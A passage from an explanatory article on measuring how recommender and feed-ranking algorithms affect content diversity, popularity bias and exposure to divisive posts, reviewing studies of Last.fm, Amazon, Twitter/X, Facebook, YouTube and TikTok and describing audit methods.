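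The researchers first trained and tested eight recommender algorithms on six months of real data. They then simulated users, each making as many choices per day as their real counterpart had made. They set the adoption rate, the chance that a choice came from the recommender's top 20 items, to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%. For the remaining choices, users picked from a set made up of 40% items popular with everyone, 40% their own past favourites and 20% random items they had never tried. At the end of each month, the researchers retrained the algorithms on the new choices. They ran every combination five times.

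At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed more recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. The Amazon results were weaker and depended on the algorithm. For Amazon customers as a group, purchases generally became more concentrated as adoption rose, while the collective effect on Last.fm was mild. With one algorithm used on the Amazon data, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Raising SpectralCF's adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

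Barlacchi and colleagues also followed users over time and found that each person's consumption became less evenly spread month by month in both datasets, whatever the adoption rate. They conclude that the individual gains in the end-of-study comparison are illusory, because the feedback loop gradually reduces diversity.

That conclusion seems too strong. The simulation's adoption rates include zero, so diversity also fell among users who never followed a recommendation. The simulation's design could cause this, since 40% of the options for independent choices were past favourites. The measure may add to the decline. If it covers each user's whole history, as its definition suggests, repeat purchases of favourites make the spread more uneven almost automatically. The Last.fm users who relied most on the recommender still had the most evenly spread listening at the end. Their listening was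 less varied than it had been, but more varied than it would have been without recommendations. Only the comparison with no recommendations isolates the recommender's effect.

The study gives a better reason to distrust the individual gains. Under SpectralCF on Last.fm, the most popular items gained almost no new listeners, and who listened to what was nearly the same at the end as at the start. People had mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew. Someone who goes from nine plays of one artist and one of another to five of each gets a much better score without hearing anyone new.

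### Generative recommenders

A newer kind of recommender works more like a language model. It gives each item a short sequence of codes, the first marking a broad group and later ones narrowing it down, and recommends an item by generating its codes in order. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* compared two such systems, TIGER and OneRec, with two conventional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, using Amazon data on office products and toys. A language model simulated roughly 5,000 office shoppers and 19,000 toy shoppers. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper saw five items and had to choose one, and then the recommender retrained.

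The generative systems kept shoppers' lists more distinct. For office products, the final overlap between two shoppers' lists averaged 0.223 with SASRec and 0.064 with OneRec. Overlap is the number of items the two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. For five-item lists, these figures are equivalent to sharing nearly two items with SASRec and fewer than one with OneRec. The variety of product categories on each shopper's list also tended to shrink more slowly with the generative systems.

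They did not stop popular items from crowding out the rest. Exposure became more concentrated with all four systems, and for office products every final Gini was between 0.966 and 0.993. For toys, a conventional system, Mamba4Rec, had the lowest final Gini, at 0.760.

The codes also showed narrowing that is easy to miss in the lists. TIGER's ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of its office recommendations at the start and 87% by the end. Variety in the last code fell much less, so the system was still recommending different items, but from a few broad groups. A news recommender that behaved the same way might offer many different articles about the economics of wind power and hardly any from the fishers' side, although nobody has tested this.

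For toys, OneRec's largest version kept 129 first codes in use, compared with 63 for its smallest. This is encouraging, but the researchers ran each configuration only once and did not check the simulated shoppers against real ones, so the ranking of the systems is more informative than the size of any effect.

### Running the test on one's own logs

Someone with access to a system's logs can start without a simulation if the logs record what each person saw, where it appeared, and what they clicked.

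1. Choose a start date and rank the items by their clicks up to then. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, define the "short head" as the smallest set of top items that together account for 80% of interactions, and everything else as the "long tail". Keep the two groups fixed, so that tail items that later become popular still count as tail items.
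2. For each later month, calculate the tail's share of what people saw and of what they clicked. Calculate the Gini for the whole catalogue as well, including items that nobody saw. For individual readers, count the different items in an equal number of clicks each month, since a longer history will contain more repeats.
3. Work out what chance would produce. In one of Holzleitner and colleagues' datasets, 8,485 users each added one rating per round to a catalogue of 8,462 items. With random recommendations, the average item would gain about one rating per round. The popularity of the items that the real algorithms recommended rose much faster than that.
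4. Compare clicks on recommendations with clicks that came from searches and direct links in the same month. If the tail is shrinking only among the recommendations, the recommender is a likely cause, though people may also use search for different purposes.
5. If the operator agrees, fill a small share of positions with items chosen at random. Clicks in these positions show how appealing an item is without help from its past popularity, much as the independent group did in Music Lab.

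The fifth step comes closest to measuring how much exposure users' tastes warrant. If tail items do as well as head items in the random positions but rarely appear anywhere else, the system is underexposing them. Correcting this may also help the operator, since *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* notes that showing varied content when the system is unsure can improve its learning and make exposure fairer.

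An evaluator can look further ahead by running the feedback loop on a copy of the data. Holzleitner and colleagues trained eight personalised algorithms, gave each simulated user 30 recommendations, had the user choose one at random, added the choice to the data and retrained. They repeated this for 50 rounds on four datasets. Almost every algorithm concentrated its recommendations on fewer items over time. Since the simulated users had no preference for popular items, this concentration came from the algorithms. The most accurate algorithms tended to recommend from a smaller part of the catalogue, so a good accuracy score does not show that an algorithm recommends a wide range of items.

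Anyone repeating this should include a run in which users ignore the recommender, and compare the other runs with it month by month. They should also repeat each run with different random numbers, because the urn example shows how misleading a single run can be. Starting the simulation a year in the past would also let them check its predictions against what people did.

### What simulations cannot show

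Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 articles and warn that simulations depend on strong assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected effects. The most important assumption is about how people choose. Holzleitner's simulated users choose at random from the list, Barlacchi's often return to old favourites, and the language-model shoppers must take one of five items, whereas real users can close the app.

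The simulations above also have fixed catalogues. In news, new articles arrive every hour and old ones soon lose their readers, which could interrupt a feedback loop or make the first few minutes of clicks decisive. The simulations all use data on shopping or entertainment, so none measures viewpoints. They can show that a mechanism is possible and which designs make it worse, but not how much a particular news app has narrowed political debate.

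An experiment on live users avoids the invented choices, but Pappalardo and colleagues point out that recommendations may still affect people in the control group through other people's choices. If half of an app's readers get a new recommender, their clicks change the popularity counts and training data for the other half. Music Lab avoided this by keeping a separate count for each world. An app could similarly train a separate model on each group of readers.

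### When losing rare items means losing a perspective

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists the marginalisation of minority expression among the harms of popularity bias, along with the under-representation of female artists. But an unpopular item doesn't necessarily express a minority view. It may be one of many rewrites of the same press release, in which case readers lose no perspective if it disappears.

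Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 articles about the wind farm, ten of them by fishers, and the recommender stops showing the 500 that people read least. If the fishers' articles are about as popular as the rest, around five remain, which is still 1% of the articles shown. If all ten are in the bottom half, people no longer see the fishers' view. The system covers 50% of the catalogue in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by measuring coverage. They have to label the articles by viewpoint and count how many from each viewpoint people still see.

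Even then, one widely read article might make the fishers' case as well as the other nine did, which would be a loss for those nine authors but hardly for readers. Or the only popular article that mentions the fishers might be by a reporter who notes their opposition and leaves out their reasons. Readers would then see the topic and the group's name, but not its perspective.

A minority view can also be popular in one place. The collaborative filters that Fleder and Hosanagar tested recommend whatever is popular among similar users, so the fishers' article could be a hit in coastal towns and never appear elsewhere. It would then have many readers and not count as a rare item. To detect this, an evaluator should count how many readers, and how many different groups of readers, see each viewpoint.

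If a viewpoint is disappearing, its articles can be compared with others that appeared at about the same time and had equally few clicks at the start. If both sets lose exposure at the same rate, popularity bias may be enough to explain the loss, and giving all rare items more exposure should help. If the fishers' articles lose exposure faster, something else is probably reducing it, such as moderation or a retrieval step that rarely selects them, and a general boost for rare items might not restore it.

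## Testing whether engagement ranking favours divisive content

The urn model counts every click the same way, but social media feeds count many kinds of reaction, some of which, especially replies, come from people who hate the post. An evaluator can check the ranking formula to see how much these reactions raise a post's ranking, and can compare a ranked feed with what the same person would have seen without ranking.

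### What a reply is worth

Engagement ranking gives each post a score for each reader:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability that this reader takes it)

The sum includes every action the company counts. In April 2023 Twitter published a list of its weights, which the software vendor PostEverywhere reproduces. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Negative feedback counted −74 and a report −369.

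Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a new wind turbine and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. Counting only those two actions, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or 0.12. If the same reader has a 4% chance of liking a post that mocks the minister who approved the wind farm and a 3% chance of replying to it, that post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5, or 0.43. The mocking post ranks well above the photo, although the reader is less than half as likely to like it, because a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, whether the reply is congratulatory or abusive.

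The negative weights limit this advantage. If the reader were also 0.08 percentage points (about one chance in 1,200) more likely to report the jeering post, the two posts would tie. A provocative post therefore does best when it annoys people enough to reply but not enough to report it.

The weights alone don't show how often such posts rank above others. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that the 2023 release left out key parameters and the data. Outsiders knew the weights but not the probabilities they are multiplied by for any real post.

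X has changed the formula since then. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X published in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The weight for a like was still 0.5, but the weight for a reply was only 5. With those weights the photo scores 0.08 and the jeering post 0.17, so the jeering post still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. X also added 15 to the reply weight for original posts by "mutuals", people the reader follows who follow the reader back, and multiplied the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. If the photo came from a mutual and the jeering post from a stranger, the photo would score higher, by 0.15 to 0.13.

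Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular reader will take an action, not the number of times people have already taken it. People often misread the weights, as in the headline of Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, which translates roughly as "copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like". The article dates the release of the weights to 13 August. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all, so a large weight on replies is not enough to show that replies dominate the ranking.

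The numbers also go out of date quickly, so any claim about how X ranks posts needs a date. By December 2026 a like counted 0.708, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X had also begun labelling posts written to attract replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to such posts no longer count. Mick could not confirm that this was in effect, because one switch is missing from the public code.

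### The same person's feed with and without ranking

Divisive posts could also be common in a feed because people choose to follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, controlled for this by collecting two timelines for each person at the same time. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the engagement ranking picked for them, and hid the page meanwhile. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

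Participants then rated all the tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order. For each tweet they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether its author was hostile to the other side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

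The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied among the chronological tweets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
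| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the ranked timelines, 46% of the political tweets expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological ones. The share expressing anger was 62%, compared with 52%. So ranking made divisive tweets more common, but they were already common in the chronological timelines.

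This is strong evidence about Twitter at that time. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results held after they corrected for testing 26 outcomes. The results were also similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets instead of the readers. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and rating twenty tweets one by one is different from scrolling past them. The chronological timeline is also an imperfect baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. If the ranking had led participants to follow angrier accounts, the comparison would understate the ranking's full effect.

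The ratings also record only how people felt straight after reading a tweet. Whether those feelings last is a matter for longer experiments.

### More of the other side, at its angriest

People saw more from the other side in the ranked timelines, so the ranking did not put them in a filter bubble. In the chronological timelines, 48% of political tweets came from the reader's own side, 11% came from the other side and 41% were moderate. In the ranked timelines, the figures were 50%, 16% and 34%.

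The entropy of those three shares is 1.39 bits for the chronological timelines and 1.45 bits for the ranked ones. Someone who measured only the variety of viewpoints would conclude that ranking had slightly widened the range of views people saw, and would miss the extra anger.

Suppose the fishers write twenty posts in a week. Twelve explain what the wind farm would do to their catch, five propose a different route for the cables, and three insult anyone who supports the project. A supporter of wind power who follows no fishers would see none of these in a chronological feed. A ranked feed might show her the three insults. She would then have heard from the other side without learning what the fishers want, and might reasonably conclude that they are unpleasant.

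To detect this, an evaluator has to label hostility separately from viewpoint. For each viewpoint, they can then compare the hostile share of the posts people see with the hostile share of all the posts available. In the fishers' case, those shares would be 100% and 15%. Listing the arguments that appear for each viewpoint also helps, since even polite posts can all repeat the same one.

The extra variety may also come from a smaller number of prominent accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Milli's data, matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. The accounts people saw were less sorted by politics in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones. But Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 participants and the chronological feeds of only 94. Six of the ten most widely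 seen accounts in the chronological feeds belonged to news organisations, including the Associated Press, CNN and Fox News, but none of those six was in the top ten in the ranked feeds.

Accounts that posted more agitating content tended to gain visibility. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility, whatever the reader's politics, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for posting style, verification and attention from Musk. These correlations don't prove why any account gained, but they show that a feed can appear to favour one party when its ranking responds to something else, such as agitation, that is more common among that party's accounts.

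### Users' values and the posts they argue with

Milli's audit shows which tweets became more common, but not which part of the formula was responsible. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked more closely at replies. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and tolerance, and installed a browser extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. An AI model then labelled the values each post expressed.

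*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but X's ranking tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values. Across the platform, the ranking promoted posts about obeying rules, keeping society safe and preserving tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

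The researchers also tracked what participants did on X for 24 hours. Likes and reposts generally went to posts that matched the user's values. Replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that slightly conflicted with their values. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but they could still strongly affect ranking if given a large enough weight. If the rest were all likes, replies would add about twice as much to the scores as likes under Twitter's 2023 weights (0.068 × 13.5 = 0.92, compared with 0.932 × 0.5 = 0.47). This is only an illustration, since those weights were more than a year old by the time of the study.

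Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* presents the finding as evidence that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That overstates the finding, because most engagement was with posts users agreed with. The proposed explanation depends on the ranking giving extra weight to a small amount of arguing.

The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, the research team writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*. The team attributes this to a feedback loop in which Democrats argue with posts they object to and the ranking then supplies more of them. A simpler possible explanation is that X showed everyone more of the posts that were popular across the whole platform, which Petrova reports were closer to Republican values. That would make the mismatch larger for Democrats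 even if they never replied to anything. Epstein told 404 Media that he would need more research to know the reason. Only X can run a direct test, which would change the reply weight for a random group of users and leave it alone for the rest.

A conflict of values can also differ from a conflict of viewpoints. The fishers might oppose the wind farm to defend a traditional way of life, while the wind company promises a secure energy supply. The ranking tended to promote both of these values, even though the two posts take opposite sides. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the debate on any particular issue reached people.

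X didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied in a post on X. He agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people into reacting. He said that in July 2026 X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

The study's data predate that change, so they can't confirm or refute the claim. The August code does contain the boost, but it adds 15 points to a weight of 5, a fourfold increase. It also only lifts friends' posts above the others. The weight on replies to strangers was still ten times the weight on likes, so the change would do little for someone with few mutuals. Bier had given a different reason when he announced it. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*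 (2026) quotes him saying that friends were missing from people's replies, which made the reply section feel like a "battleground".

### How sharing can push out the middle

Ranking can favour extreme posts even if nobody argues. *Ranking for engagement*, a 2026 paper by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio in the *Journal of Public Economics*, shows this with a mathematical model. In the model, people's beliefs about some fact form a bell curve centred on the truth, and so do the positions of the available articles. Most people prefer to click on articles from their own side of the middle, and everyone is more likely to click on articles near the top of the list. After reading an article, a person may "highlight" it by liking or sharing it.

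People highlight only articles close to their own position, and those with extreme beliefs do so more often. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that someone is willing to highlight is

p = 1 − exp(−d² ÷ 2)

where d is their distance from the middle in standard deviations. It is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% for someone one standard deviation away and 86% for someone two away. The platform then ranks articles by popularity. A click counts 1, and a click followed by a highlight counts 1 + η, so η (eta) is the extra weight on highlights.

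Suppose 60 people click on an article proposing a smaller wind farm and 3 of them share it, while 20 people click on an article calling the project a fraud and 10 of them share it. If η is 0, the moderate article leads by 60 points to 20. If η is 10, the moderate article scores 60 + 30 = 90 and the fraud article scores 20 + 100 = 120. The fraud article then takes the top position, where more people will click on it. It overtakes the moderate article once η reaches about 6.

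As η rises in the full model, the articles people click on shift away from the middle and towards both ends. Engagement also increases, so the company has a reason to choose a high η. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing highlights to weaken that incentive. They also find that personalised rankings increase polarisation further, because each side's list then depends more on what its own members share.

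The model's other main result, that a high η also spreads misinformation, depends on its assumption that the truth lies in the middle of the range of opinion. That may be reasonable for questions like how many birds the turbines kill, where people's beliefs are noisy guesses around a right answer. It makes less sense for questions about what to do. The fishers' view is rare but not necessarily false, and a ranking that favoured moderate posts could also stop people from seeing it.

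The economists use Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of early 2018 as evidence. The update gave more weight to shares and reactions and less to clicks. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information moved towards more extreme positions after the update, compared with people who didn't. They also became more hostile to the other side. This fits the model, but the update also made rankings more personalised, and the two groups could have drifted apart for other reasons, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment that assigns people to different feeds at random.

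The shrinking share of moderate tweets in Milli's audit also fits the model. The model doesn't include angry replies, since people in it only promote what they agree with. On a real platform, shares from committed supporters and replies from irritated opponents could both raise a post's ranking.

### What authors learn to write

The research so far treats the supply of posts as fixed, but authors can see which of their posts do well and may adjust what they write. If the fishers' cooperative reaches 200 people with a careful account of its catch records and then 20,000 with a furious attack on the minister, its next post may well be furious too.

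Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people learn which kinds spread, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. This would affect even people who never use a ranked feed, because the people they follow would be writing posts to do well in one.

This would also distort audits like Milli's. If every author had already learned to write angrily, both timelines would be full of angry posts and could differ very little. An auditor might then report that ranking had no effect when its effect was largest. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture this change in what people write.

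Clementson's article is a commentary, and the evidence for the argument is still mostly circumstantial. People like Mick read each release of X's code and tell authors which habits will lose them points. X also has a label for posts that fish for replies, which suggests that some authors write them. Efstratiou and colleagues add that the platform later introduced ways for users to earn money, giving users another reason to seek a larger audience. None of this shows how much authors have changed what they post. A better test would follow the same authors before and after a known change in the weights, and compare their posts on X with what they write at the same time on a platform that ranks posts differently. Outsiders could attempt this because X now publishes dated versions of its weights.

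### Does the ranking just give people what they want?

A company could reply that people choose to read or answer these posts. Economists call what people choose their revealed preference and what they say they want their stated preference. Revealed preference supports the ranking, since people in Twitter's own experiments spent more time on the platform with it than with a chronological feed. Participants in Milli's audit also rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall.

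For political tweets, users preferred the chronological selection. When someone replies to a post to say it is wrong, that shows she wanted to reply, but it isn't good evidence that she wants to see more posts like it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) also found that feeds ranked by users' chosen values differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones.

Stated preferences can also mislead, because people may describe the reader they would like to be. Do Won Kim and colleagues found that young adults often consume low-quality content while saying they prefer better, according to the University of Maryland's *New Findings on Stated vs Revealed Preferences in Social Media*. Behaviour is not a fully reliable guide to what people want either, because they can only choose from what a feed shows them. A company could cite that behaviour to justify its ranking, but the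 ranking partly shaped the behaviour.

Even if each person got exactly what they wanted, their choices would affect others. In the Germano model, people who read articles they agree with don't harm anyone else when η is 0. When η is higher, each share also changes what other people see, so people in the middle who share very little get a feed that reflects what the most committed users want.

However, ranking tweets by what people say they want would not necessarily show them a wider range of views. Milli and colleagues took the twenty or so tweets that each participant had rated, scored them by whether the participant wanted to see them (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no"), and built a new timeline from the top ten. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement timeline. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side, and the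 hostility it removed was mostly aimed at the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

This could be partly because there were so few tweets to choose from. The engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so a calm tweet from the other side may not have been available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A platform has thousands of candidate posts for each reader, and nobody outside the companies knows how many are calm ones from the other side.

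## Separating the system's effect from people's own choices

Suppose that 10% of a platform's posts about the wind farm argue the fishers' case. For one supporter of wind power, the share is 4% among posts from the accounts she follows, 3% in her feed, and 1% among the posts she clicks on. Of the total drop of nine percentage points, six come from her choice of accounts, two from her clicks, and only one from the platform's ranking.

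In any system where people follow accounts, an evaluator can separate the system's effect from a person's own choices by measuring a viewpoint's share among all available posts, posts from accounts the person follows, posts shown on the screen, and posts the person opens. Each share is the baseline for the next. However, the stages affect one another. The person may follow some accounts because the platform suggested them, and can only open posts the ranking shows them.

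### Facebook's 2015 study, stage by stage

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, followed news stories through these stages for 10.1 million American users who gave their politics on their profiles. The data covered 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from July 2014 to January 2015. They scored each link by the average politics of the people who shared it. They called a story "cross-cutting" for a liberal if it was aligned with conservatives, and for a conservative if it was aligned with liberals.

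If liberals had received stories from random users, about 45% would have been cross-cutting, but only 24% of the stories their friends shared were cross-cutting. For conservatives, the figures were 40% and 35%. The ranking then made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely than a like-minded one to appear on a liberal's screen, and 5% less likely on a conservative's. Liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story they saw than on a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17% less likely. The last two rows of the table apply these percentages in turn.

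| Cross-cutting share of stories | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Clicked on | 21.5% | 29.8% |

The ranking reduced the share of opposing views each group saw by only about one percentage point. It could have had a much larger effect, because only 903 million of the 3.8 billion stories that friends shared were shown.

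Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. Conservatives' clicks support this conclusion. For liberals, however, the ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking (8% against 6%), so the conclusion holds for them only if choosing friends counts as choosing news. That is hard to justify, since the researchers point out that Facebook friendships mostly come from school, family and work.

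### What the critics said

The authors disclosed that they worked for Facebook and that the company funded the study. They wrote that it had placed no restrictions on the design or publication beyond its data policy and ethics review. They also released aggregate data and code, but outsiders couldn't repeat the study from the raw logs, and the company had an obvious interest in the conclusion. Facebook (2015) did acknowledge in its announcement that the feed leaned slightly towards each user's own side.

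Most of the criticism was about the interpretation. In the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), the communication researcher Christian Sandvig argued that ranking and choice can't be weighed against each other, because users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered. He compared the study to asking whether smoking or mining is worse for coal miners who smoke. He thought the study should have said that both ranking and choice made people's news more one-sided.

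He also reported, from the study's appendix, that a link at the top of the feed was about 10–15% more likely to get a click than the same link in fortieth place. The ranking figure counts a story as seen wherever it appears on the screen, and the click figure adjusts for position. So if Facebook had placed cross-cutting stories lower down, neither figure would include the clicks they lost as a result.

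The algorithm also affects the friends stage, since friends share what they find in their own ranked feeds. The economist Callum Shaw used data from Facebook's owner, Meta, on how Americans of different political leanings engaged with news between 2017 and 2019 to measure how strongly sharing by one political group predicted what other groups saw. Like-minded clustering on this measure rose by 117% when Facebook updated its algorithm. People probably didn't change their friends that fast, so a network that researchers infer from what people see already includes the effects of ranking.

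The study also included only users who stated their politics in a form the researchers could use. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, objected that the journal had left the details of who was in the study to the supplement. Sandvig calculated that only about 4% of Facebook users qualified. In a follow-up, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the Facebook team put the figure at 25% of active American adults. The two percentages apparently have different denominators, but either way the sample was an unusual minority. The team's preliminary analysis also found that people with weaker stated politics had more cross-cutting news at every stage, so the typical user's news may have been more mixed than the table suggests.

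### What each kind of audit can show

Few evaluators will ever have Facebook's logs. The main alternatives are to build test accounts or to ask users for their data.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | What the system serves in response to known behaviour | Whether real people behave that way |
| Paired bots | How a real person's viewing differs from following recommendations | What that person would watch with no recommender |
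| Donated data | What real people saw | What people who don't volunteer saw |
| Platform data | Every stage, for millions of people | Usually nothing that outsiders can check |

Scripted accounts, often called sock puppets, let researchers control what each account watches. If two new accounts differ only in what they have watched, and their feeds differ consistently over repeated runs, the difference in feeds comes from the system. But a script that accepts every recommendation does not behave much like a person. Records of real browsing show what people clicked on, but not what else the system offered them.

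Donated data can capture both, as in Milli's audit of Twitter. Collecting such data is expensive and intrusive, and volunteers may differ from everyone else.

Platforms can also isolate the ranking's effect most directly by running experiments on their own users. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) describes one that Guess and colleagues ran with Meta. Facebook users who switched to a chronological feed saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The ranking had therefore been narrowing their exposure to some degree, regardless of what they would have clicked on.

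Surveys are much weaker for separating the system's effect from people's own choices. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, asked 451 Romanian Facebook users in spring 2025, among other things, whether the opinions in their feed reinforced their existing beliefs. Someone could answer yes because of the ranking or because of whom they follow, and the answer doesn't show which.

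### YouTube: following the recommendations or following the person

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined real behaviour with test accounts. The researchers drew 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Thirty-two were centrist and 93 included varying amounts of far-right video. The researchers over-sampled far-right histories because they made up only about 1% of the histories that included news.

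In early 2023, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. Of the other three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. The team also had bots switch from a far-right history to a centrist one. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, although a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

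Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, makes their viewing more moderate. This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards extreme content. It is weaker evidence about what people would watch without recommendations, because the people in the sample presumably found some of their videos through them.

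Suppose the homepage offers fourteen moderate videos and one far-right video, and a viewer always picks the far-right one. A bot choosing at random would pick it one time in fifteen. Comparing the bot with the viewer would make the recommender look moderating, even though it supplied every far-right video the viewer watched.

This may explain why earlier audits seemed more alarming. An audit by Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 scripted accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics. Recommendations can lean towards a viewer's side and still be milder than what the viewer picks. The paired-bot experiment is limited because the bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days and the partisan scores apply to whole channels. It also doesn't show how YouTube's recommendations worked before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce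 "borderline" content.

### TikTok during the 2024 election

TikTok leaves less room for choice because the next video plays without the user selecting it. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, tested its recommendations with scripted accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. They created 21 new accounts every week from late April to early November 2024. Eighteen first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, and the other three skipped this step. All 21 then watched the videos TikTok recommended for six days. Over the whole study, the accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos in total.

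Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did, while the Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more from the other side. Much of that cross-party content was attack material. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, by the same team, reports that Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic content 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican content 5.8% of the time. As in Milli's audit, greater exposure to the other side came with more hostile content.

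TikTok might have shown more Republican videos simply because they were more popular. The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would show if it picked videos by likes, comments, followers and so on, and the real skew was larger than any of them predicted. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), estimates that a hidden kind of engagement would have to differ between the parties 98 times as much as likes do to explain the result. The strength of this evidence depends on how big the difference in likes was. The obvious candidate for the hidden engagement is whether people watch to the end, which TikTok uses and outsiders can't see.

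The training videos weren't perfectly matched either, because the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. If TikTok treats a senator's channel differently from an influencer's, the result would look partisan even if party played no part. The team doesn't claim that TikTok intended the skew. The same team's 2023 audit of YouTube in the United States found a lean to the left, so the method doesn't always find a skew in the same direction.

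The amount of political content jumped after the training and then declined as the accounts watched more videos, though it stayed above the level for untrained accounts. The recommendations therefore showed no sign of the runaway spiral that people often imagine.

### How an average misled people about Twitter

In 2021, Huszár and colleagues published results from an experiment on nearly two million Twitter users, some of whom had kept a chronological feed. They found that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left on average. A ranking that treats both sides identically can produce the same difference, so the result does not by itself show that the algorithm favoured the right.

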